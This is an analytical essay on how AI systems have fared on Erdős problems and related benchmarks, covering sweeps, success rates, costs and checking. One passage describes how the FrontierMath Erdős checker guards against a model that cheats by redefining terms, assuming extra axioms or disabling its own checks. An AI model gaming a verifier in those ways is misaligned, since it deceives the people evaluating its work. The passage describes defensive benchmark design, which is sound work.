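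An entry can change category long after its solution is announced. In January 2026 Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to prove problem 281. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Then somebody found an earlier solution, and the proof was moved out of the section for new solutions. Tao had judged GPT's argument to be rather different from earlier proofs, so the model may well have worked out the proof itself. Because the discovery of earlier solutions can only remove entries from that section, recent counts of new solutions are probably a little too high.

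Formal proofs may be the fastest-growing category. In September 2025, only about three of the solved problems had a solution in Lean. By October 2026, 313 did, more than half of the total. Willems's data does not show who wrote these solutions, but such a large increase in thirteen months would be hard to explain without AI. Most of this work did not add to the count of solved problems.

The wiki also carries warnings, including that some problems are misstated. In November 2025 an AI system proved problem 124 in Lean. In a Lean community discussion (2025), Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question in that form in at least one source. But that version was much easier than the one mathematicians cared about.

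Counts of solutions can also mislead because failures go unreported. Tao (2026) recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both successes and failures when they try AI models on open problems. The success rate there for Erdős problems was "a percentage point or two". At that rate, the models would still solve roughly six to fourteen of the more than 600 open problems. Tao expected most of these to be among the easier problems and saw no sign that the models were close to solving the median one.

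### From problem 728 to the unit distance conjecture

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. These attempts later produced the first accepted new solution. They found that the model made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. Price would then paste each solution into a fresh chat and ask for a check, repeating this until the result looked sound. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 as the first of its kind, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977.

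On 4 January 2026 they had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier one. The problem is whether a! × b! can divide n! × (a + b − n)! for infinitely many choices of a, b and n in which a + b exceeds n by about a fixed multiple of log n. The exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Forum users also took the problem to require that a and b stay well away from 0 and from n, which rules out trivial answers.

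The proof takes n = 2m, a = m and b = m + k. After cancellation, the question becomes whether the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r. It always does for k = 1, and the difficulty is letting k grow like log m. Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, 2 + 2 in base 3 is 11, with one carry, and C(4, 2) = 6 is divisible by 3 exactly once. A counting argument shows that some numbers m produce enough carries for every small prime at once. The proof is neat but uses standard tools.

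Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, checked the argument in Lean. Tao called the result a milestone but added several qualifications. The AI had worked "more or less autonomously", but after feedback on a first attempt. It had solved a version of the problem that the website's community had to reconstruct. Nobody had found the result in the literature, but similar results had been proved by similar methods.

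Tao also noticed that the more AI had contributed to a solution, the simpler the solution tended to be. He attributes this partly to a selection effect, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. People can run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems at little cost, so such systems end up solving the ones with straightforward answers. On harder problems, the human usually planned the strategy and the model did some of the steps.

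That pattern weakened in the spring. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) recounts that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of problem 1196 and got a solution. The problem concerns primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Tao and other specialists wrote the paper with Price and Barreto.

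On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, problem 90 on Bloom's list. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Equally spaced points on a line give n − 1 such pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives more, because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in many different ways, which puts many pairs of grid points at the same distance. The grid's count grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most mathematicians believed him.

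The model found an arrangement that does, using algebraic number theory, which nobody had applied successfully to this problem. Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper, in which Tim Gowers, another Fields medalist, said he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". People improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another old Erdős conjecture, which says that as a set gets larger, the number of its distinct sums or products must grow quickly. Bloom, who had been the sharpest critic of the October announcement, endorsed this one.

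### The count fell while the results got better

Before AI, the site gained about 17 solved problems a quarter. The figures below count the changes from open to solved that Willems found in the public file.

| Quarter | Changes to solved | What AI was doing |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 52 | Finding old papers |
| January to March 2026 | 44 | First minor new proofs, including problem 728 |
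| April to June 2026 | 44 | Problem 1196 and the unit distance conjecture |
| July to September 2026 | 31 | Further results from OpenAI, three of them on Erdős problems |

There were 171 changes over the whole year, a resolution rate of roughly 25 percent a year, twice the earlier rate. Not all of that increase is due to AI. Bloom added a comment section in August 2025, and a lively community grew up around it in the autumn. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, made progress on problem 1102 that November without AI. He was defending his argument to Tao in the comments within hours.

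The count fell by 40 percent during the year, even though AI went from looking up references to refuting an eighty-year-old conjecture in the same twelve months. This is a problem for anyone hoping to use the count as a warning. Forgotten solutions probably ran low after January, and there were too few new proofs to replace them. Every entry also counts equally, so the unit distance result was one of 19 changes in May.

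Checking also slowed the count. After problem 1196 made headlines and GPT-5.5 came out, Tao reported nearly twenty claimed solutions awaiting assessment, up from one or two at most. Bloom complained of 100- to 200-page papers that an AI had written and checked and no human would ever read. The final quarter's count is probably too low for this reason, since the file shows only one change between 9 September and 17 October and none of the solutions from OpenAI's October release.

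The wiki's categories of contribution would have been a better guide to what came next than the total number of solutions. AI first contributed literature searches, then a small original proof in January (problem 728), and a major proof four and a half months later. In February, Scientific American wrote that AI was "nowhere near" solving major open problems. Someone who tracked the kind of contribution rather than the number might have doubted that. But this is a single sequence read with hindsight, and several years of minor results could equally have followed problem 728.

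### The dispute over the list as a yardstick

Supporters of the list point to its more than 600 open problems of every difficulty. A small improvement in AI should lead to a solution to at least one of them, whereas tracking the seven Millennium Prize problems would show no progress for years. The range of difficulty also suits AI because its abilities are uneven. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that AI companies saw the appeal of the problems once they were all in one place. By January 2026, Google DeepMind had run Gemini on about 700 of them.

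Bloom himself objected to using the whole list this way. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the problems "vary hugely in difficulty, importance", and previous effort. Many of those that AI solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until the website revived them, and the solutions were simple modifications of known techniques. Carlo Pagano, who worked on several of the problems with Google DeepMind, also wanted tests on questions of broader interest. The site's problems are weighted heavily towards number theory and combinatorics, where language models do well, so fast progress on them may be weak evidence of fast progress in other fields.

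Early evidence favored Bloom. Most of the solutions in the 2025 surge were found in existing literature, and the first new proofs were minor. But he objected to counting solutions, and never claimed that AI could solve only easy problems. He makes an exception for problems 90, 146 and 183, which are famous and the subject of many papers, and calls their solution by AI a "watershed moment". He roughly estimates that AI had solved only three to five problems of that caliber by August 2026, a small part of any yearly total. That month he selected 68 of the hardest and most interesting open problems so that people could measure progress on them separately.

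The supporters were right that the list would show AI's progress early. It registered weak systems in 2025 and strong ones in 2026, which few other catalogues could have done. However, it did not weight problems by difficulty.

Tao's estimate that AI could solve one or two percent of the problems was reasonable in January but out of date by autumn. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent on Bloom's 68 hard problems, already a higher share than Tao had allowed for the entire list, easy problems included. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, a quarter, by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. Nobody knows how many attempts that release took, so this share is not a success rate. But it makes it hard to believe that the typical Erdős problem, which is easier than these, is still well beyond what AI can solve.

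It is also getting harder to measure how fast people solve these problems without AI. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI solves them. Tao has stepped back from the community to get other work done. Willison (2026) quotes his warning that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumor of somebody working on one can set off a rush of AI attempts. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising questions. If experts avoid the listed problems or keep the best new ones to themselves, nobody will be able to measure the unaided human rate again, and forecasters will have to rely on the rough figure of 13 percent a year from 2024 and 2025.

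## Sweeps of whole lists: one AI system tried on every open problem

In a sweep, researchers run one AI system on every problem in a list and report both failures and successes. In contrast, people mostly add entries to Tao's wiki after an AI has contributed something. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counted wiki entries on literature searches for 77 Erdős problems and on formal proofs for 184, using data up to June 2026. These counts can't be converted into success rates because the number of problems tried is unknown. Researchers can also repeat a sweep on the same list with a later system, so a higher success rate can't be due to easier problems.

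### From 700 open problems to four new solutions

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's sweep of the Erdős problems. From 2 to 9 December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its answers in ordinary mathematical prose. An AI verifier checked them, and 212 passed.

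Mathematicians then read those 212 answers. Most were not specialists in the relevant fields, so they sorted the answers quickly and picked 27 for specialists to examine. The team eventually judged 200 answers clearly right or wrong and left 12 undecided, some because the question itself was open-ended. Of the 200, 137 had fundamental flaws and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, nine matched existing solutions and four appeared to be new, though two of those four settled only part of a problem.

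| Stage | Answers | Share of the 700 tried | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the AI verifier | 212 | 30.3% | |
| Graded right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct as the problem was meant | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| New, and settles the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Someone could describe almost any of these percentages as the share of open problems that Aletheia solved, yet the largest figure for correct answers, 31.5 percent, is about 110 times the smallest, 0.3 percent. For a forecast, the right denominator is the 700, because the 200 are only the answers that looked good to a verifier. The shares of the 700 may still be slightly too low, since the human team did not read the 488 answers that the verifier rejected.

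The 50 misdirected answers partly resulted from the set-up. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site, so it often chose the wrong meaning of a technical term. Other misdirected answers resulted from Erdős's own errors. In a 1995 paper, he stated Problem 75, which is about infinite graphs, without a condition on the graph's size. Bloom's site copied that statement accurately, and Aletheia correctly solved the problem as written instead of the one Erdős intended.

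### Solutions found, rediscovered and looked up

Feng and colleagues sort the 13 meaningful answers into four classes. They call two of the answers autonomous resolutions, meaning that Aletheia found the first known solution to the whole problem. One of these, for problem 652, follows immediately from published theorems. Problem 1051, the more interesting of the two, is whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational when a₁, a₂, a₃, … are increasing whole numbers that grow at least as fast as c^(2^n) for some c greater than 1.

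Aletheia proved that the sum must be irrational. Suppose it were a fraction p/q. Take the part of the sum left after the first n − 1 terms, and multiply it by q and by the product of a₁ to aₙ. All the denominators cancel, so the result is a positive whole number. Aletheia showed that the numbers aₙ would then grow very regularly, with aₙ close to L^(2^n) for some L greater than 1. In that case the product is about L^(2·2^n) and the leftover part about L^(−3·2^n). Multiplied together, they shrink towards zero as n grows, so the result can't always be a positive whole number.

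Two more answers are partial solutions. Problem 654 asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia placed half the points on the vertical axis, at heights 3^k and −3^k, and half on the horizontal axis, at positions 2^k and −2^k. From any point, the points on the other axis come in pairs at equal distances, so each point has fewer than ¾n different distances to the others. No four of the points lie on a circle, because that would require a power of 3 to equal a power of 2. This settles the question as stated on Bloom's site, but Erdős elsewhere also required that no three points lie on a line, and Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong.

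Four of the answers are independent rediscoveries, meaning that people found an earlier proof after Aletheia had found its own. For example, Problem 397 asks whether two different products of central binomial coefficients, the numbers C(2m, m), can be equal in only finitely many ways. Aletheia found an infinite family of examples, so the answer is no. A nearly identical problem, which a forum user had called "too easy", was on the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

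The last five are literature identifications, meaning Aletheia found a published solution. One of them, Problem 705, concerns points in the plane, with a line joining any two that are exactly one unit apart. It asks whether three colors are always enough to give joined points different colors when the lines form no short cycles. Paul O'Donnell had shown by 2000 that three colors are not always enough.

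Which classes should count depends on the forecast. A rediscovered proof adds nothing to mathematics, but it may show as much ability as a new one. Counting all eight new or rediscovered answers gives a rate of 1.1 percent, which is too high if the model learned some of the solutions in training. Feng and colleagues searched its reasoning logs for copying, but they couldn't tell from the logs what it had learned earlier, and they warn of "subconscious plagiarism". They consider this very likely for problem 1089, because Aletheia repeatedly mentioned a sequel to the paper that contains the answer.

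The number of new solutions also kept falling, though never because of a mathematical error. It was once as high as nine, then fell as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. It fell again after publication, when van Doorn noticed that Aletheia's answer to part of problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted on another problem's page in November 2025. The comment was too recent to be in the training data, and the logs contained no visit to that page, so the version of 5 February 2026 counts the answer as a rediscovery. This reduced the number of new solutions from five to four and left the total at 13.

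Feng and colleagues think none of the four would make a research paper on its own, and they compare some to student exercises. Like Bloom, they attribute the long wait for solutions to obscurity rather than difficulty. But AI could do more at the time than Aletheia's low rate suggests. Within weeks, people using other AI systems had found apparently new solutions to six problems that Aletheia had tried and failed to solve, including problem 728.

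### Nine Lean statements from seven problems

A second DeepMind sweep used Lean, so people did not need to check the proofs. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran the agent AlphaProof Nexus on every open Erdős problem with a statement in Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of problems written in Lean. There were 353 such statements in early February 2026.

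The agent starts from a Lean file with a gap where the proof should be. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro break the proof into smaller steps, and Lean reports any errors. AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system for olympiad problems, tries to fill the remaining gaps. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs so the copies spend more time on the promising ones. The search stops when it has a complete proof or has run for 3,000 rounds.

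The agent resolved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5 percent. Formal Conjectures often has separate statements for parts and variants of a problem, so these are not nine Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom traced how the nine results affected the original problems.

| Problem | Statements resolved | Effect on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | Settled |
| 152 | 1 | Settled |
| 846 | 1 | Settled |
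| 26 | 1, a variant | Settled, because the agent disproved a weaker claim than Erdős's |
| 741 | 2 | Marked as solved, but one reading of "density" is still open |
| 12 | 2 | Still open, with one of its three parts unanswered |
| 138 | 1, a variant | Still open |

Only four problems are therefore settled beyond dispute. Dividing four by 353 gives 1.1 percent, but this somewhat understates the rate per problem because the 353 statements cover fewer than 353 problems.

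Two of the nine successes came from a single idea. Both are parts of Problem 12, which asks how many members an infinite set of whole numbers can have up to N if no member divides the sum of two larger ones. One part asks whether this count can always stay above a fixed multiple of √N, and another asks whether it can grow almost as fast as N itself. The agent proved that both are possible, and the second result implies the first.

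The construction for the √N part groups the members into widely separated blocks. All members of a block are within 10 percent of one another, so the sum of two members is strictly between two and three times any smaller member of their block, and the smaller member can't divide it. Each block also has its own odd prime, which divides every member of the block and leaves remainder 1 in all later blocks. A sum that includes a number from a later block leaves remainder 1 or 2, so no member of the earlier block divides it. The agent also ensured that no three members of a block were evenly spaced, which the argument does not need.

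Erdős and Sárközy posed the problem in 1970, and several mathematicians had published partial results. After the proofs became public, people noticed that a small change to the construction in the 1970 paper would have answered both parts. Going unsolved for 56 years is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard, even when people have worked on it.

The new solutions cost a few hundred dollars each, but that figure leaves out the 344 failures. If every attempt cost $300, the sweep cost over $100,000, or nearly $12,000 per resolved statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried a much simpler agent, without AlphaProof or the rankings, on the nine statements the full agent had resolved. It resolved all nine, but at greater cost on the hardest. They did not report running it on the other 344, so the test could not show whether it would solve any that the full agent missed.

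Aletheia's success rate of 0.6 percent in December and AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5 percent a few months later do not establish a fourfold improvement. Both systems had so few successes that their 90 percent ranges almost touch, at 0.2 to 1.3 percent for Aletheia and 1.3 to 4.4 percent for AlphaProof Nexus. AlphaProof Nexus's range should be wider still, because some of its nine successes are related. The lists also differ, since volunteers had written only some of the Erdős problems in Lean, and probably favored those that were easy to state.

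### 492 conjectures about integer sequences

The *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* (OEIS) allows a cleaner comparison because several systems have tried the same conjectures from it. It catalogues sequences such as the prime numbers, along with contributors' conjectures about them. Tsoukalas and colleagues collected 2,649 open conjectures and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were interesting, not famous and well suited to automated proof. An agent wrote these in Lean, and eight were dropped for technical reasons. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the remaining 492, or 9 percent.

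The system's rate on this list was more than three times its rate on the Erdős statements. Since the system was essentially the same both times, the difference comes mostly from the lists.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave the 492 conjectures to general-purpose language models with a few simple tools, such as Lean and software for calculations. A model had to prove or disprove each one within a budget of $50 per conjecture. The paper also tried a random sample of 100 with a budget of $200 each.

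| System | All 492, $50 each | Sample of 100, $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% | not tried |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 36–41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 36–41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tried | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not tried | 44% |

The range of 36 to 41 percent covers both models and three versions of the agent. One version could search 476,000 mathematics papers and another organized its work more elaborately, but neither did noticeably better than the simplest version.

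Spending made more difference. Each tenfold increase raised the share of conjectures resolved by roughly ten percentage points, with no clear sign of leveling off at $200. The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved cost an average of $10 each. If it used the full $50 on each of the 345 others, the cost including failures was about $127 per resolution.

The rise from 9 to 30 percent is better evidence of progress than any comparison between the Erdős sweeps, because the conjectures stayed the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in AlphaProof Nexus, came out in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. The cost per resolved conjecture was about the same for both systems. Since Opus had the simpler agent, the improvement probably came mainly from the model.

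Some of the gap may come from looser checking. People reviewed all 44 of AlphaProof Nexus's results and found the Lean statements faithful, whereas Adamczewski used the statements as they were. One conjecture says that a sequence, shifted by some number of places, matches another sequence shown in a figure in a published paper. The Lean version defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, so a shift of zero proves it immediately. Claude Opus 4.8's total fell from 147 to 144 under a second proof checker, which rejected its solutions to five defective statements and accepted two proofs that had overloaded the first checker. But even if a third of the 147 failed human review, 98 would remain, more than twice AlphaProof Nexus's 44.

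A high solve rate on this list is weaker evidence about harder mathematics. Zhi-Wei Sun, a prolific author of conjectures, proposed 37 percent of the 492. For nearly half, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so few people may ever have tried them. One typical conjecture is that 43 is the largest number that has at most two different digits in every base from 3 up to one less than the number itself. An AI proved this for $5. It checked every number from 44 to 288, then showed that any larger number has three different digits in some base close to its square root.

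### What a sweep leaves out

A sweep tries every problem in a list, but people choose which problems go on the list. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection that the 353 statements came from, names Wikipedia, MathOverflow and Green's list among the collection's sources. Contributors add problems that interest them and that they can state in Lean, and they often include simpler versions of a hard question. The collection has grown steadily, so a later sweep of everything in it would use a different denominator. To measure progress, researchers would have to test the original 353 again.

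Sweeps also leave out questions that mathematicians haven't yet stated. Among stated questions, sweeps that use Lean favor fields whose basic definitions are already in its library. Tsoukalas and colleagues succeeded mostly in combinatorics, number theory and optimization, where the library is well developed.

Human checking limits how quickly a sweep can produce a reliable rate. Aletheia took a week to go through 700 problems, but the results did not appear until January 2026. For Feng and colleagues, the longest step was finding out whether a correct solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question. Lean cannot check either, so experts also had to compare the nine resolved Lean statements with the original problems. Aarhus University credits its mathematician Gergely Bérczi with choosing suitable problems and validating solutions.

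Experts can also disagree about a proof written in prose. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth rejected it because an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without details. Because they could not agree, the team published another of Aletheia's proofs, which Barreto later verified in Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes an AI system that has since formalized a more general theorem in 8,513 lines.

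Checking also delayed the announcement of results. Aletheia had solved problem 1051 by 9 December, almost four weeks before GPT-5.2 solved problem 728. But DeepMind waited until it had checked the whole sweep, so the public heard about problem 728 first.

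## FrontierMath Erdős: a fixed list with a fixed budget

A sweep of every open Erdős problem mixes famous questions with forgotten ones, so two systems with the same success rate may have solved problems of very different difficulty. In September 2026 Epoch AI released a smaller and harder test, FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski built with Bloom. It has 68 conjectures, all of which were open in August. Each AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The software around the model is fixed and public, and nobody helps the model during the attempt. The test therefore gives a resolution rate per problem attempted, with a known number of problems and a known budget.

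### How Bloom chose the conjectures

Bloom picked about a tenth of the 652 problems that were open on his website. Adamczewski and Bloom say that each problem's solution, if a person had found it, had to deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. Bloom had no target number and set no upper limit on difficulty. Many of the problems he chose carry large prizes from Erdős, but many carry none, and he left out some problems with large prizes. He had earlier objected to using the whole website as a yardstick because it contains too many obscure questions. Most of the problems he chose have occupied mathematicians for decades.

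Some of the problems are easy to state. The Erdős–Straus conjecture is that for every whole number n above 2, the fraction 4/n is the sum of three different fractions with 1 on top. For n = 5, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20.

Bloom also wanted the problems to be independent, so that solving one would not immediately settle another. The exception is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colors you need to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7. A model in this test has to prove or disprove a definite statement, so the problem appears as three conjectures, one for each number. A proof of any one would disprove the other two, so all three would count as solved. Another problem appears in two parts, so the 68 conjectures cover 65 problems.

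Some problems on the list are still loosely related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as {1, 2, 5, 7}, in which every pair of members has a different sum. Bloom would be surprised if a single insight solved all seven, but if one did, a model's score would rise by ten percentage points.

He calls the selection "very personal and subjective" and admits a heavy bias towards topics that both he and Erdős liked. This does little harm when comparing two models on the same list, but it matters more when judging how AI is doing in geometry or analysis, because the list is mostly number theory and combinatorics.

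### Why a disproof counts, and how the checker works

Each conjecture is stated in Lean. Volunteers had already written 50 of the statements for Formal Conjectures. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems. At launch, Epoch AI was looking for further expert review because its own staff are not Lean specialists. An error in a statement could turn a hard problem into an easy one, as happened with Erdős's own wording of problem 124.

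A model resolves a conjecture by proving either the statement or its negation. Since the problems are open, nobody knows which of the conjectures are true. If only proofs of the statement counted, every false conjecture would be an impossible task, and even a perfect model would score below 100 percent by an unknown amount. Two of the first five conjectures that AI resolved were false, so they would not have counted. A few tasks may still be impossible, because Lean's axioms might not be enough to prove or disprove some of the statements.

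The model works in a sealed environment with Lean, mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but no internet. Each candidate proof, written in Lean, goes to a second sealed environment, where Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean, checks it on the assumption that the model may be trying to cheat.

Comparator first checks that the submitted theorem is identical to the trusted statement, including every definition it depends on. Without this step, a model could redefine "prime" and prove something trivial. Next, it rejects any proof that assumes more than Lean's three standard axioms. This also catches unfinished proofs, because Lean treats its placeholder for a missing step as an extra axiom. Finally, it reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel, so a model gains nothing by switching off the checks in its own environment.

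The procedure avoids most of the human checking that slowed the Aletheia sweep, because people check the questions once, before any model sees them, and nobody has to read a proof to score it.

### Two resolutions at about $10,000 each

Epoch AI tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. It reached its budget limit on the other 66. The same model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with known answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its score of 3 percent on the conjectures leaves far more room to measure later models.

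The cost per resolution has to include the failures:

(66 × $300 + $218 + $247) ÷ 2 = $20,265 ÷ 2 ≈ $10,100.

Adamczewski and Bloom get roughly the same figure, $10,000 per solution, by dividing $300 by 3 percent. This is an average over the whole list, not the expected cost of solving a particular problem. A few months earlier, AlphaProof Nexus had cost nearly $12,000 per resolved statement, assuming it spent $300 on each attempt, and its problems were mostly much easier.

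OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI metered spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later recalculated every cost and counted only resolutions that came in under $300 at Astra's actual prices. This removed a third success, a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. The failures still counted, since a model that fails with $550 would presumably also have failed with $300.

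One remaining flaw is that the model's budget display still showed about $140 left when it had actually spent $300, and the model might have worked differently if the display had been correct. The run must also have cost about $37,000 rather than $20,000. It produced three resolutions, at about $12,000 each, so the price per resolution hardly depends on which budget one uses.

The uncertainty from small numbers is much larger. Epoch AI's charts show error bars of one standard error, which for a success rate p on n problems is

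√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.029 × 0.971/68) ≈ 0.020.

The score is therefore 2.9 percent, plus or minus 2.0 points. The symmetric error bar is a crude approximation because there were only two successes. An exact 90 percent range runs from 0.5 to 9.0 percent, which puts the cost per resolution between about $3,300 and $57,000.

The formula wrongly gives an error of zero for the other four models. A model with a true success rate of 4 percent would have about a one in sixteen chance of resolving none of 68 problems. The scores alone are also weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than any one of the others. If two equally good models had two successes between them, there would be about a one in four chance that a particular one of them had both.

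### What the repeat attempts reveal about luck and budget

These error bars treat the 68 conjectures as a random sample from a larger supply of hard problems. Someone who cares only about this list needs to know instead how much the score would change if the same model tried the same problems again. Epoch AI made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Adamczewski and Bloom do not count these further attempts towards the score, but report every resolution, including those from the original run.

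| Problem | Result | Resolved in | Cost of each resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 attempts | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 attempts | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 attempts | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and resolved five conjectures, or about $44,000 each. The attempts after the original run were less productive than this average. They cost more than $180,000 and added only problems 548 and 571, since the original run had already resolved problem 1.

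Luck had little to do with the score at a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved problems 74 and 126 for less than that in all ten attempts, and never resolved any of the others for so little. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 another three. These repeated successes are much better evidence of the model's lead than the scores of two and zero, because an equally capable rival would very probably have resolved both problems on its first try.

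The size of the budget mattered more. We can use the costs in the table to estimate roughly what GPT-6 Astra would have scored with other limits. At $200, for example, four of the six attempts at problem 74 and two of the four at problem 126 would have finished within budget. One attempt at each problem would then be expected to produce 4/6 + 2/4, or about 1.2, resolutions.

| Budget per attempt | Expected resolutions | Expected score |
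|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| $200 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| $300 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| $500 | 2.6 | 3.8% |
| $1,400 | 3.2 | 4.7% |

Cutting the budget by a third would have reduced the model's expected score by nearly half. The bottom two rows are less reliable and probably too low, because some failed attempts may have stopped well before $1,400. A model that tracks its spending may also work differently with a smaller budget.

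Luck matters more with a large budget, because the model then solves problems 1, 548 and 571 on some attempts but not others. If the frequencies in the table of repeats are the true chances, a single pass through the list would resolve two conjectures 22 percent of the time, three 44 percent, four 28 percent and all five 6 percent. The same model could score anywhere from 3 to 7 percent, so a lead of one or two problems over a rival would be very weak evidence that one model is better.

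The true chances for problems 548 and 571 could easily be below one in three, since each is in the table only because one attempt happened to work. Other problems may also have small chances of being solved that have not shown up yet. But GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without a success, so its average chance on them is probably below 1.7 percent, which would add at most about one resolution per pass. Retrying most of the list with the same model therefore looks like a waste of money.

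### Short proofs and the burden of Lean

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. For n = 4, the powers of 2 give {1, 2, 4, 8}, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that it can be smaller than any such fraction if n is large enough.

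Problem 74 is about graphs, which are collections of points with lines joining some of them. Suppose that for any n points of a graph, you could delete a few of the lines among them and then color the points with two colors so that joined points differ. The number of deletions may grow with n, but only very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly this number grew, such a graph could still need infinitely many colors. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the growth is slow enough, three colors always suffice.

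The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The conjecture says that a graph on n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every tree on k points, for any k up to n. GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. List the n points in every possible order, and in each list mark one later point that has a line to the first. If the graph has m lines, each line can supply the first point and the marked point in two ways. The marked point can take n − 1 positions, and the other points can come in any order. The total is

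2m × (n − 1) × (n − 2)! = 2m(n − 1)!.

The model then shows that if the graph lacks some tree on k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. It proves this by building up the tree step by step. The bound gives 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more lines than that must contain every tree on k points.

Bloom had expected that any solution from his list would very likely contain important new ideas, though he said some might be surprisingly simple. He describes this solution as "surprisingly short and elegant", and the solutions to problems 74 and 126 as elementary. He thinks the proof of problem 571 is the most difficult of the five, and expects mathematicians will need some time to see how it relates to earlier work. So even a leading expert who tries to choose hard problems can't reliably tell which ones have an easy solution that everybody missed.

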